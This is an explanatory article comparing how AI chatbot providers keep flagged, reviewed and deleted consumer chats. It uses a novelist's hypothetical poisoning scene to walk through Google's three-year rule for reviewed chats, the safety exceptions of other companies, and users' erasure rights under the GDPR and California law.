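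How much longer Google keeps a chat because of a review depends on the user's automatic deletion setting. A review can double the time at the default setting and multiply it by twelve for someone who chose 3 months. For someone who chose 36 months or turned off automatic deletion, the three-year rule matters mainly if they delete the chat themselves.

Google saves temporary chats, and all chats while Keep Activity is off, with the user's account for 72 hours. Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a chat to answer in context. Google says it needs the chats for the full 72 hours for reasons such as a possible system failure.

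Sending feedback can extend those 72 hours to three years. Suppose the novelist has turned off Keep Activity and complains one evening that Gemini refused her question about arsenic. Google collects the complaint and the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. This could include a question she asked that morning about a rash. A specially trained team reviews the material, and Google may then keep it for up to three years.

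### Review as the trigger

Google says people review "a subset" of chats but doesn't give its size. Some reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google also has people review chats to keep Gemini safe and to deal with violations of its terms, including its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy.

In April 2024, Google told users that it picked a random sample of chats for review to improve its models. The sentence about reviewing chats for safety and policy violations is missing from a copy of the Hub dated September 2, 2025, but it was there by May 5, 2026. Under random sampling, a review revealed nothing about a chat's content. Now a review might mean that the chat looked suspicious, but the chat might still have been picked at random.

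Google mentions flagged interactions only where it explains its legal grounds under European and British data protection law. It lists reviewing them as an example of investigating possible violations, but gives no retention period for them. A flagged chat that nobody has read therefore seems to be kept for the ordinary period, unless Google relies on its broader exception for abuse prevention. The novelist couldn't tell which period applied to her scene, because Google doesn't promise to tell users when someone has read a chat.

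Google may keep the poisoning scene for three years because a reviewer checked it, even if the reviewer recognized it as fiction and dismissed the flag. If nobody had reviewed the scene, her deletion would probably have removed it. Keeping reviewed chats makes more sense for quality reviews, where a person has rated an answer or written a better one and Google would lose that work along with the chat. In a safety review, the result ought to matter more than whether the review happened.

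The location that Google keeps with a reviewed chat is probably approximate, because Google generalizes it to an area of more than three square kilometers with at least 1,000 users before storing it with a user's activity. The Notice doesn't list classification scores among the data Google collects, so it has no equivalent of Anthropic's seven-year limit for scores.

Reviewers may see chats that the user didn't mean to have with Gemini. Gemini can start by accident when it detects a noise that resembles "Hey Google", and if it responds, Google treats the input like any other. Users can also import chats from other AI services. If the novelist imports her ChatGPT conversations, Google may use them in the same ways as her Gemini chats, and a reviewer could read one that she has since deleted from ChatGPT.

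Google doesn't say whether the three years start when the user writes the chat or when the reviewer reads it. At the default setting, a reviewer could read a chat 17 months after the novelist wrote it. If the three years start at the review, Google could keep the chat until almost four and a half years after she wrote it. It's also not quite clear whether three years is a maximum. Google says in the Notice that it keeps reviewed chats for "up to three years", but in its explanation of Keep Activity it says data reviewed by service providers is "saved for three years".

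### What turning off Keep Activity does

Turning off Keep Activity stops Google from having people review future chats to improve its services, unless the user sends feedback. People can still review those chats, and temporary chats, for safety.

Under Google's written policy, turning off Keep Activity used to offer more protection. In April 2024, Google promised that if a user turned the setting off, future conversations would not go to human reviewers. By September 2, 2025, it had added that reviewers could still help keep Gemini "safe and secure" while the setting was off. In May 2026, Google still described this kind of review only for chats with Keep Activity off, but by August 10 it had explicitly added temporary chats.

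If the novelist writes her poisoning scene in a temporary chat and a safety reviewer reads it the next day, Google would delete the chat two days later under the 72-hour rule, but could keep it for three years under the rule for reviewed chats. Google doesn't say which rule takes priority. However, the three-year rule has no exception for temporary chats, and the 72-hour rule describes how long Google keeps a chat *with the account*, so Google could also keep a separate copy. It is safer to assume that a reviewed temporary chat can last three years. This probably happens to few temporary chats, since a reviewer normally has only three days to find one.

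Google may also process chats to create anonymized data and use that data to improve its services, regardless of the user's settings, including Keep Activity. The Notice gives no separate retention period for anonymized data.

### The narrower promise about the account link

Google used to promise that it would disconnect a chat from the user's account before any reviewer saw it. It narrowed this promise in stages during 2025, and the promise now covers only chats that Google sends to outside service providers.

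| Version of the Hub | When Google disconnects a chat | What Google says about reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2024 | Before reviewers see it | Kept separately and not connected to the account |
| March 24, 2025 | Before reviewers see it | Kept separately and not connected to the account |
| August 18, 2025, with the Notice of May 20 | Before reviewers see it (Notice); before service providers receive it (answers) | Kept for up to three years, with no general statement about the link |
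| September 2, 2025 | Before service providers receive it | Not connected to the account if service providers reviewed them |
| August 10 and October 26, 2026 | Before service providers receive it | Not connected to the account if service providers reviewed them |

Google's official version of March 24, 2025, still had all of the old wording. By May 20, Google had removed the statement that it kept reviewed chats separately. By September 2, it had also removed the promise about reviewers in general. The August and September 2025 versions are copies on another company's website, so their dates are less certain.

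Google's email to users, *Important updates in Gemini Apps* (2025), already contained the narrower promise in August, according to a copy on a personal blog. The passage about human review began with "As before", which gave readers little reason to check whether the promise had changed.

The new wording makes no general promise that Google's own employees see chats without the account attached. The Notice says that human reviewers include trained reviewers from Google's service providers, which implies that there are others. TechRadar's *From chatterbox to archive*, an early report on Gemini, cited TechCrunch in noting that Google hadn't made clear whether its reviewers were in-house or outsourced. This mattered less then, because Google promised to disconnect the chats from users' accounts in either case.

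The most likely reason for the change is enforcement, which requires Google to keep conversations linked to accounts. The timing fits, since the September 2025 version, which lacks the general promise, is also the earliest known version to mention human safety review while Keep Activity is off. But Google may have rewritten the text without changing its practice. It still promises to disconnect reviewed *feedback* from the account, and doesn't limit this promise to service providers. In its *Chat AI Privacy Hub*, an undated page for another product, Google also still promises to disconnect conversations before reviewers see them.

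These explanations could both be partly right. Google clearly needs the link when it investigates a threat, but has little need for it when it checks an answer about train times. It could promise to disconnect every chat that people review for quality and say that safety reviews work differently. Users can't tell from the current Hub whether an employee who reads a chat to rate Gemini's answer also sees whose chat it is.

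Google's reason for not deleting reviewed chats along with a user's activity is that they aren't linked to the user's account. That reason doesn't apply to a chat that an employee reviewed with the account still attached. Google could presumably find that chat, which would make it easier for the user to rely on the right to erasure. But the Notice allows Google to keep every reviewed chat after the user deletes their activity, regardless of who reviewed it.

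A chat that has been disconnected from a user's account may still contain details that identify the user. In 2024, Google told users that automated tools helped remove identifying information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, from the chats it selected for review. Google's current answer about human review doesn't mention these tools. Google may still use them, but users can no longer rely on a statement that it does.

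### Keeping data beyond three years

In its current Notice, Google reserves the right to keep "some data" longer than three years when this is necessary for legitimate business or legal purposes, such as security, preventing fraud and abuse, and financial record-keeping. The clause is similar to OpenAI's safety exception and also has no maximum period.

This clause is also the most likely to cover a flagged chat that nobody has read. Google would only have to show that it needed the data to prevent abuse, not that a person had reviewed the chat or confirmed a violation. The word "necessary" sets some limit, but Google initially decides what is necessary. The clause also doesn't require Google to remove the account link, so a chat could stay connected to its author for longer than three years. Google doesn't say how often this happens, if ever.

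The Notice of May 20, 2025, set a three-year limit for reviewed chats and didn't mention keeping them longer to prevent abuse. The clause allowing that appears in the Notice of September 2. Google may not have gained a new power that summer, because the Notice supplements its general privacy policy, which may already have allowed longer retention.

### Shorter periods for developers

Google's periods for developers are much shorter. For the Gemini API and AI Studio, Google keeps all prompts, their context and the outputs for 55 days to detect abuse, whether or not a system has flagged them. On Google Cloud, if classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days. In September 2025 that limit was 30 days, and customers could apply to opt out. A later page with the 90-day limit still included the opt-out form, but the current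 page no longer lists it for Google's ordinary models. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. For the Cyber Permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days even if no classifier has detected anything. Google doesn't train models on the Google Cloud logs, but it uses reviewers' suggestions on consumer chats to improve Gemini. This may explain why it can keep a harmless consumer chat for three years after a quality review, but a suspicious Google Cloud prompt for only 90 days.

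## Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Mistral and others, and how all the rules compare

Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Character.AI all reserve the right to keep some data for purposes such as safety, security or enforcement. Their clauses on this set no maximum period for consumer chats, so these companies resemble OpenAI more than Anthropic or Google. They differ more from one another in how long they keep ordinary chats and in what has to happen before they can keep a chat longer.

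### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft says in an undated FAQ that it stores conversations with Copilot, its consumer chatbot, for 18 months by default, which is also Google's default for Gemini. It keeps uploaded files for up to 18 months, then deletes them automatically. Users can delete one conversation or their whole history at any time, but Microsoft doesn't say how soon it then removes the text from its own storage. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to remove it within 30 days.

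Microsoft has people review some conversations to improve Copilot and for "digital safety", and it investigates chats that it suspects violate its code of conduct. Users can't opt out of human review. The FAQ lists no separate retention period for flagged or reviewed chats. If the ordinary rule applies to them, Microsoft would delete the novelist's poisoning scene after 18 months or when she asked, whether or not it was flagged.

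Microsoft's general privacy statement allows a longer period. Under it, Microsoft retains and preserves personal data, including users' content, when it has a "good faith belief" that this is necessary to combat harmful or illegal behavior, keep its products secure or enforce its terms. The statement's examples of content are Outlook emails and OneDrive files, but the wording is broad enough to include a Copilot chat. Microsoft needs only this belief, even if no person has read the chat or confirmed a violation, so a flag alone might be enough. The clause has no time limit.

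Microsoft broadened its general grounds for retention in April 2026. According to ConductAtlas, the previous policy tied retention to users' expectations and deletion controls, while the revised one lists broad purposes, including improving products and protecting safety and security. ConductAtlas advises organizations to look up retention periods in each product's policy instead of the central one. For Copilot, the place to look is the FAQ, which gives no figure for flagged chats.

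Microsoft also works with outside research organizations that review Copilot conversations, for example to study how people search for extremist content. It doesn't say how long these organizations can keep what they read, or whether they lose access when a user deletes the chat.

Business customers have had more protection from human review for abuse than consumers, who cannot opt out of it. On a page about Copilot for Microsoft 365, an earlier name for the workplace product, Microsoft says it monitors for abuse in real time and has opted the service out of human review.

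### Meta AI and Grok

Meta's ordinary rule was so open-ended that the company hardly needed a safety exception. King and colleagues quote its 2024 privacy policy, under which Meta keeps information "as long as we need it" to provide its products, comply with the law, or protect its own or others' interests. The same standard applies to harmless and abusive chats with Meta AI. King and colleagues concluded that Meta appears to have no limit on how long it can keep chats.

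The ordinary rule for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is closer to OpenAI's. xAI stores a chat until the user deletes it, according to Comparitech's consumer review *Is Grok safe*. ConductAtlas quotes an undated clause in which xAI promises to delete the data within 30 days after that, unless it needs to keep it for "legal, compliance, or safety purposes". The clause doesn't define "safety", which could mean the user's own safety, other people's, or the security of xAI's systems.

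xAI's addendum for Europe gives some idea of how much data this could involve. To detect or prevent illegal activity and breaches of its terms, xAI processes users' content and feedback along with account, communication and technical data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes a passage in which xAI also reserves the right to use feedback to ensure the "security and integrity" of its service. The passage explains how xAI collects, uses and discloses feedback, but not how long it keeps it. A thumbs-down on Grok may therefore have a safety use too, with no stated end.

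In July 2026 Musk made a much broader promise than the written policy. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that Grok Build, the company's coding tool, had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes in one test for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Musk responded that the company, now also called SpaceXAI, would delete all user data uploaded until then and that "zero anything whatsoever" would remain.

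It's unclear what this meant for data that xAI was keeping for safety. Some of that data would remain if the company made an exception for it, but deleting everything may have destroyed evidence that its safety staff still needed. Musk may have meant only the files from Grok Build. The promise shows that a company with an open-ended exception can still decide to delete data early, though users can't check that it did.

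### Mistral's assistant

The French company Mistral AI renamed its assistant from Le Chat to Vibe in its privacy policy of July 27, 2026. Mistral keeps chats until the user deletes the conversation or the account. ConductAtlas' comparison with the April version shows that only the product's name changed in the sentence stating this rule. The new policy now also counts data that Mistral reads from connected services as user input, as Anthropic's does.

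Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?* says that Mistral keeps deleted chats for a "short grace period", both to prevent accidental loss and for "monitoring and legal retention purposes". Mistral doesn't say how long this period lasts. A few weeks would be enough to protect against accidental deletion, but legal retention can take years, so the period may not always be short.

Mistral AI's clearest figure for abuse monitoring applies to developers. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), effective November 28, sets a period of 30 days for most prompts and outputs sent through its API. Mistral began keeping this data in May 2024, according to Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024). The November policy also allows Mistral to use consumers' chats for moderation and abuse monitoring, but gives no period for that purpose. Mistral calls its list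 of periods illustrative, so it may keep data for purposes with no listed period.

It's also uncertain whether Mistral's staff read chats that an automated system flags. Mistral AI's *Can other people view my conversations?* lists three situations in which another person may see a chat, which are when the user reports it to support, shares a link to it or sends feedback on it. Automated flags aren't on the list. Taken literally, this means nobody would read the novelist's scene just because a classifier flagged it, but that rule would make moderation difficult, and the list may be incomplete.

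Reporting a chat could cause it to be kept longer than a flag would. Under the November policy, Mistral keeps technical support data until it has dealt with the request and for five years afterwards. Mistral doesn't define technical support data, but it uses chats for customer support, so a chat the novelist reports might count. Anthropic's rule on feedback has a similar effect.

Under the November policy, Mistral keeps a user's name for five years after they delete their account, and account data such as a phone number for one. Mistral promises that its teams will access data kept for these longer periods only to meet legal obligations or handle disputes, which rules out using it for routine abuse monitoring. The policy conflicts with Mistral's product documentation, where *Privacy* warns users that deleting their account permanently deletes all their prompts, outputs and personal data.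 The warning may still be accurate for the chats themselves.

### DeepSeek and Character.AI

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) keeps a user's input for as long as the user has an account, according to its privacy policy of February 10, 2026. Users can delete their chat history in the settings, but DeepSeek gives no deadline for removing it from its storage. When DeepSeek no longer needs the data, it may anonymize it instead of deleting it.

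DeepSeek has a specific rule that it may keep the data of people who break its terms "as necessary to process the violation". This is narrower than OpenAI's ban clause because it requires a violation, so a mistaken flag shouldn't be enough. It also has a natural end, once DeepSeek has dealt with the violation, whereas OpenAI's purpose of protecting its services never ends. A lawyer could at least argue that a case closed in March doesn't justify keeping the chat until December.

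However, DeepSeek can also keep personal data when it has a legitimate business interest, such as the "safety, security and stability" of its services, even if there was no violation. If its classifiers flagged the novelist's scene by mistake, DeepSeek could still keep the scene for this reason, and the policy again sets no maximum retention period.

Character.AI, where people create fictional characters and chat with them, is vaguer still. In an undated clause quoted by ConductAtlas, the company warns that some information may be exempt from deletion requests. It "may retain certain information for legal compliance and to secure our Services", but doesn't specify what information or for how long. Terms.Law, which scores companies' terms, found no fixed retention schedules in the policy.

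Character.AI also reserves the right to keep a Character active after its creator has deleted their account and everything else, if other people can use the Character, as another ConductAtlas record shows. The reason is to avoid disrupting those users, not safety. If the novelist made her poisoner a public Character and put her own name and hometown in the description, those details could stay online after she left. Character.AI advises creators not to include such details.

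### The rules side by side

The table covers only the rules that let a company keep a consumer chat longer than usual because of safety, abuse or review. "Not stated" means the rule doesn't include that detail, though the company may give it on another page, as Anthropic does with its two-year limit in a help article. The rows for Meta, xAI and Character.AI are based on clauses that King and colleagues or ConductAtlas quote, and Meta's clause dates from 2024.

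| Provider | Trigger | What is kept | Stated maximum | Clock start | Account link | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated flag | Text and scores | 2 years for text, 7 for scores | Not stated | Removed from text before training, but can be restored for enforcement; not stated for scores | Flagged data can remain |
| Google | Human review | Chat and related data, such as device type and location | 3 years | Not stated | Removed before outside reviewers see the chat; otherwise not stated | Reviewed chats remain |
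| OpenAI | Fraud, abuse or security; a ban is one example | Not clearly stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Removal within 30 days unless an exception applies |
| Microsoft | Belief that keeping data is necessary for safety, security or enforcement | Personal data, including content | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for flagged chats |
| Meta | Need to protect its own or others' interests | "Information" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
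| xAI | Legal, compliance or safety need | "The data" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Removal within 30 days unless an exception applies |
| Mistral | Monitoring or legal need | Chats | Not stated; "short grace period" | User's deletion | Not stated | Removal after the grace period |
| DeepSeek | Violation of its terms, or a safety interest | Personal data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for violations |
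| Character.AI | Legal compliance or security | "Certain information" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Some data may be exempt |

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

Google's three years are longer than Anthropic's two, but Google's rule may affect fewer people. If a company adds chats at a steady rate and keeps each one for the full period, the number in storage is the number added each year times the number of years they are kept. In an invented example, two companies each handle a million chats a year. One flags 1 percent of them and keeps those for two years, so it has 20,000 in storage at any time. The other has people review 0.1 percent and keeps those for three years, so it has 3,000.

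In this example, the three-year rule leads to more stored chats only if the number of chats people review is more than two-thirds of the number the other company's classifiers flag. Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers, because Google doesn't publish how many chats people review, and Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans but not how many chats it flags.

The order also depends on how often the user deletes chats. If the novelist never deletes anything, Copilot removes her harmless chats after 18 months, while Mistral and DeepSeek keep them for as long as she has an account, so their rules on abuse would make little difference until she closed it. If she deletes every chat the same evening, how long the providers keep her text depends almost entirely on their safety exceptions.

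Ranking companies by their longest published figure would penalize those that publish the most. Anthropic's seven years for scores is the largest number in the table, but no other company in the table states a limit for scores. A company without a stated limit would rank better even if it kept its scores for twenty years.

A retention period listed as "not stated" could be short or long. DeepSeek might process a violation within a week, or keep the chat for years because the violation led to a lawsuit. For a worst-case estimate, it is safest to assume that a missing maximum is longer than any published one. That assumption would be an unfair way to judge what the companies actually do, since some that give no figure may delete flagged chats sooner than Anthropic does. It is more useful to compare companies by which event starts the longer period and whether a user could ever identify a date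 by which that period had ended.

### What independent comparisons have found

The most detailed independent comparison is still the 2025 study by King and colleagues. It covers six American members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. The study leaves out Perplexity, which the researchers considered a small startup with less developed privacy practices, and Character.AI, which they classed among firms whose staff had been hired away by a larger company. It also doesn't cover xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek.

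For each company, the researchers started from the main privacy policy and followed its links. They then opened new accounts to find the documents that users see when they sign up or change their settings. They coded the texts by hand, using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work. They didn't use language models for the coding because they were concerned about errors. This is a careful way to find out what companies disclose, but it can't show what they actually store or whether they meet their own deadlines.

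The main reasons they found for keeping some chats indefinitely were trust and safety investigations and quality assessment. Their summary table lists Amazon as a "yes" for indefinite retention. Amazon's written policies didn't mention chat data, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and retain conversations. If the "yes" is also based on this notice, the table treats an unstated retention period as an indefinite one. The "yes" would then be a reasonable warning to users, but weaker evidence than a company's statement that it never deletes chats.

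In their discussion of how long Anthropic keeps data, King and colleagues give 30 days for users who have refused training and five years for everyone else, but they don't mention the two-year limit for flagged chats or the seven-year limit for scores. They acknowledge that they didn't code every sub-policy, which may explain the gap. Few users are likely to find these safety rules if a research team that examined 28 documents left them out.

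Some of the findings are also out of date. Microsoft's May 2025 policies excluded the contents of uploaded files from training. According to its current Copilot FAQ, Microsoft may train on uploaded images and files after taking steps to remove identifying information. This change concerns training, but retention rules can change just as quickly, and the researchers noted that several policies changed while they were working. They plan to follow the policies over time and add more companies.

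*Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study, lists long retention among the causes for concern and recommends that consumers opt out of training whenever they can. Opting out does not shorten how long providers keep flagged chats.

Surfshark, a security company whose 2025 study King and colleagues cite, counted how many of 35 types of data each of ten chatbots collects, but not how long they keep it. Meta AI and Gemini collected the most types. Terms.Law gives Character.AI 35 points out of 100 for retention and deletion, but that score combines the lack of a schedule with the survival of public Characters, which are problems for different users.

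Services that archive policies, such as ConductAtlas and Open Terms Archive, can show when a clause changed, which a study of policies from a single month can't. For instance, Open Terms Archive's record of Mistral's 30-day rule gives developers the date Mistral began keeping their prompts. But companies often put their retention periods in help pages, which an archive may not track.

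## What deleting a flagged conversation does

A provider keeps a deleted chat for about a month, but can keep it for years if it was flagged or a person reviewed it. The effect of deleting a chat therefore depends on whether a flag or review came first. Users usually don't know whether a classifier flagged their chat, or when.

### Four sequences

If a classifier flags the novelist's poisoning scene before she deletes it, deleting it doesn't cancel an extended retention period already in force. The flag alone triggers extended retention at Anthropic, but not at Google.

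Deleting the scene stops anyone who gets into her account from reading it there. But it also removes her copy, and OpenAI warns that its support staff can't restore a deleted chat. If she later has to convince a reviewer that she was writing fiction, the company may have the scene when she doesn't, so it is better to export a chat before deleting it.

In the second sequence, she deletes the scene first, and a classifier flags it while the provider still has the text. Anthropic applies its two-year limit if its systems flag "your chat or session", and it doesn't require the flag to come before the deletion. If it detected a suspicious pattern across several chats on the twentieth day, the two-year limit would probably replace the remaining ten days. The user could cite Anthropic's promise to clear deleted chats within 30 days, but if deletion blocked later flags, people who misuse Claude could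 avoid the two-year limit by deleting each chat as soon as they had their answer.

OpenAI may still be able to use deleted chats during this month. In a court filing, News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing the company, describe searchable "30-day tables" in which OpenAI keeps its logs before deleting or compressing them. They quote OpenAI as saying at a May 2026 hearing that it preserves even data marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back". The quotation comes from OpenAI's opponents and doesn't specify what the company goes back for. Still, it suggests that OpenAI keeps deleted chats for longer than its systems need to delete them.

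Google tells users that deleting their activity doesn't remove chats "already reviewed by service providers". Read literally, this means a chat still waiting for review should be deleted. Google doesn't explain what happens if it has already sent a copy to a reviewer who hasn't opened it.

A later flag can't restore text the provider has already removed. If the provider introduces a stricter classifier next year, it can run it only on chats it still has. So if a user deletes an unflagged chat, it can be mistakenly flagged for only about a month after that.

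The third case is a temporary chat, which at OpenAI works much like an ordinary chat that the user deletes straight away. This gives some protection against later flags, but not against a classifier that flags the text during the conversation. Google's 72-hour retention period leaves even less time for a late flag. The user also has no saved copy to export, which makes it harder to identify the chat in a later request.

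The fourth case is a user who deletes her account after a ban. The provider may want to keep some data so it can recognize her if she comes back. Anthropic's two-year rule has no exception for closed accounts, and OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to keep data from banned accounts after deletion. OpenAI also keeps a record of each erasure request to show that it complied. At Google, deleting the whole account removes some data that deleting chats doesn't, such as how often she uses Gemini, but it's unclear whether it also removes reviewed chats that Google has disconnected from her account.

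A banned user who thinks the ban was a mistake is better off exporting her chats and appealing before she deletes anything. Otherwise she may delete the harmless conversations that support her case, while the provider keeps the one that led to the ban.

### A chat from March 1, 2026

Suppose the novelist writes the scene on March 1, 2026, a classifier flags it the same day, and she deletes the chat on March 5. The table shows the latest date each provider could still have the data under its normal limits. It also includes the date for a chat that no exception covers, for comparison.

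| Provider and data | Latest date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, text if there had been no flag | April 4, 2026 | 30 days from deletion |
| Anthropic, flagged text | March 1, 2028 | Two years from the chat |
| Anthropic, classification scores | March 1, 2033 | Seven years from the chat |
| Google, chat that a person reviewed | March 1, 2029 | Three years from the chat; someone read it before she deleted it |
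| OpenAI, text if no exception applies | April 4, 2026 | 30 days from deletion |
| OpenAI, text kept for safety | No date | OpenAI relies on its safety exception |

Anthropic and Google don't state when their longer retention periods start. In this example, the start date makes little difference because the chat and the flag have the same date, and counting from the deletion would add only four days. If a Google reviewer read the scene on March 4 and the period ran from the review, it would end on March 4, 2029.

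The dates also hold only if no legal dispute, investigation or other open-ended exception keeps the data longer, and if the novelist sent no feedback. If she had allowed training, Anthropic might also keep a de-identified copy until about March 2031.

The timing of the flag can matter much more than the start of the period. If Anthropic's systems had flagged the scene on April 2 instead, when the company had two days left to delete it, the company could have kept it for two years.

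If Anthropic keeps the flagged text for the full two years, deleting the chat on March 5 doesn't get that text removed any sooner. Deleting the chat is still worthwhile because one left in her history can stay there after March 2028, whatever limit applies to the safety copy.

### Erasure and objection in Europe

European users have legal rights as well as a delete button, mainly under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the United Kingdom's similar version. A company must normally answer a request under these laws within one month, or three in complex cases. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the user that she can complain to a data protection authority.

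Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on certain grounds. The most relevant for a flagged chat are that the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that the user has successfully objected to the processing. The right doesn't apply where the company needs the data for one of these reasons:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or national law, or a public task
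- public health
- archiving, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair that work
- making or defending legal claims

Security and abuse prevention are not on this list, but a company may not need an exception. If it still needs the novelist's scene to prevent abuse, she may have no ground for erasure in the first place. The dispute is then about whether the company really needs the scene. Her position is strongest if a reviewer has dismissed the flag, because the company then has to explain how keeping a scene from a crime novel prevents abuse.

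Article 21, the right to object, puts more of the burden on the company. It applies when a company relies on its "legitimate interests", as OpenAI and Google both do for at least part of their abuse prevention. The user has to give reasons based on her own situation. "The text is a chapter of my novel, and a false record could harm me" is a much better reason than a general dislike of data storage. Once she objects, the company must stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. While the company considers her objection, she can ask it to store the chat without using it for most other purposes.

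The right to object under Article 21 doesn't cover every safety record. OpenAI sometimes relies on protecting a person's "vital interests" instead, and gives alerts about teenagers' safety as an example. If it kept a conversation about self-harm on that basis, the user couldn't object and would have to argue under Article 17 that OpenAI no longer needed the chat.

OpenAI accepts requests through its privacy portal or by email. Google has a form in its help center, and users can also start a request in Gemini by selecting "Report legal issue" below an answer.

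### California's security exception

The California Consumer Privacy Act also gives people a right to have their data deleted, but a business may refuse a request if it reasonably needs the data to help ensure "security and integrity", as long as its use of the data is necessary and proportionate. The law defines that phrase to include resisting malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions and protecting people's physical safety.

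A threat against a neighbor would easily fit this exception. The poisoning scene is a harder case once a reviewer has recognized it as fiction, because the company would have to explain why it still needs the text. A Californian can argue that the company no longer needs it, but her case is weaker than a European user's because California law explicitly lets companies refuse deletion for security reasons.

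The right to deletion also covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer. A company could therefore argue that it must delete the scene the novelist typed, but not the classification score that the company produced itself. The separate right to know what a business holds is broader and can cover some conclusions the business has drawn about a person.

### Asking for flags and scores

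Export tools are a poor way to check for flags. OpenAI lets users export their "ChatGPT history and data", but its privacy policy doesn't specify whether this includes flags or scores. Anthropic's article on storage doesn't explain how users could see their scores. If an export contains no flags, the user can't conclude that none exist. The export may also leave out a chat she deleted, even if the provider still has a copy.

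Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to request a copy of her personal data and information about how the company uses it. The company must tell her how long it plans to store the data or, if it can't give a period, the criteria it will use to decide. Because this right concerns her own data, she can ask for a more specific answer than the general list of factors in OpenAI's policy.

A classifier's score linked to a user's account is probably personal data. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. The score is also an assessment of something an identifiable person wrote.

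The company might not have to disclose everything. Under the GDPR, the right to a copy must not harm other people's rights, and trade secrets may limit what the company discloses, though they don't justify refusing all information. A provider might tell the novelist that it flagged her scene for violence on March 1 but withhold the exact score, because people could use scores to learn how to stay just below the threshold. That would be a reasonable compromise, since the category and date matter more to her than the score.

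A useful request would ask the company:

- whether it still has any copy of the chat of March 1, including in its safety or review systems
- which flags and scores it has linked to the chat or account, with their categories and dates
- whether a person read the chat, and what that person decided
- why it is keeping each item, and for how long
- whether it has given the chat to anyone else

In the example, the novelist should send her request to Anthropic well before March 2028, while the company may still have the text the score was based on.

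### When the provider can't find the chat

Users who would otherwise have a right to erasure may be unable to get a conversation deleted once the provider has de-identified it. This affects the reviewed chats that Google has disconnected from users' accounts and the de-identified copies that OpenAI exempts from its 30-day deletion promise. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep anonymized or de-identified data for research or statistics beyond its other retention limits, and states no maximum.

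Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it can't identify the person behind the data normally doesn't have to grant access or erasure, or collect more data just to identify her. But she can supply information that makes identification possible. The novelist could send Google an unusual sentence from her scene and ask it to search the reviewed chats. She would need a copy of the scene to do this, which is another reason to export it before deleting it. It isn't clear how much searching Google would have to do.

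The GDPR still covers a conversation after a company removes its link to an account, if someone can use separate information to reconnect it to a person. The law doesn't apply to data that is truly anonymous.

For flagged chats, a provider's defense that it can't find the user's data is often weak. Since Anthropic can trace flagged text to a user to enforce its rules, it can hardly claim that it can't find the text when that user asks for erasure. California's law helps users less here, because it excludes de-identified data and doesn't require businesses to re-identify it.

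### The New York Times preservation order

For about four and a half months in 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep most ChatGPT users' deleted chats, whether or not they had been flagged. The order came from a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times and other publishers claimed that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they wanted to use records of its answers as evidence.

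In January 2025, the publishers asked for an order requiring OpenAI to preserve all its chat logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted to delete. The publishers renewed their request in May, and she granted it on May 13. Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

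OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations, too many to examine individually, so the publishers would have to work with a sample. They worried that if people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete their chats, a sample of the remaining chats would make the practice look rarer than it was.

Deletions can make a problem look rarer than it was. Suppose 1,000 out of a million chats reproduce a news article, and users delete half of those chats but only 10 percent of the others. Of the 899,600 chats left, 500 would reproduce an article, or about 0.056 percent. A sample of the remaining chats would therefore underestimate the original share, 0.1 percent, by almost half.

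In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) replied that nobody had shown users behaved this way. It argued that ordinary people didn't use ChatGPT to read the publishers' articles, and that the publishers had implicitly accepted that at least 99.994 percent of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. It also pointed out that API customers can't choose individual logs to delete, so they couldn't be deleting logs to hide what they had done. This seems a strong objection to including the API in the order, but the court kept the API in.

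In a second *Order* on May 16, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider her first. She did not decide whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate. She also left open whether deleted chats differed from the others, and asked both sides to propose a way to test this. At a hearing on May 27, she stressed that the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

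OpenAI then took its objection to District Judge Sidney Stein, who rejected it on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reported that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference was enough for him to uphold the order, even though the publishers hadn't proved that users did this.

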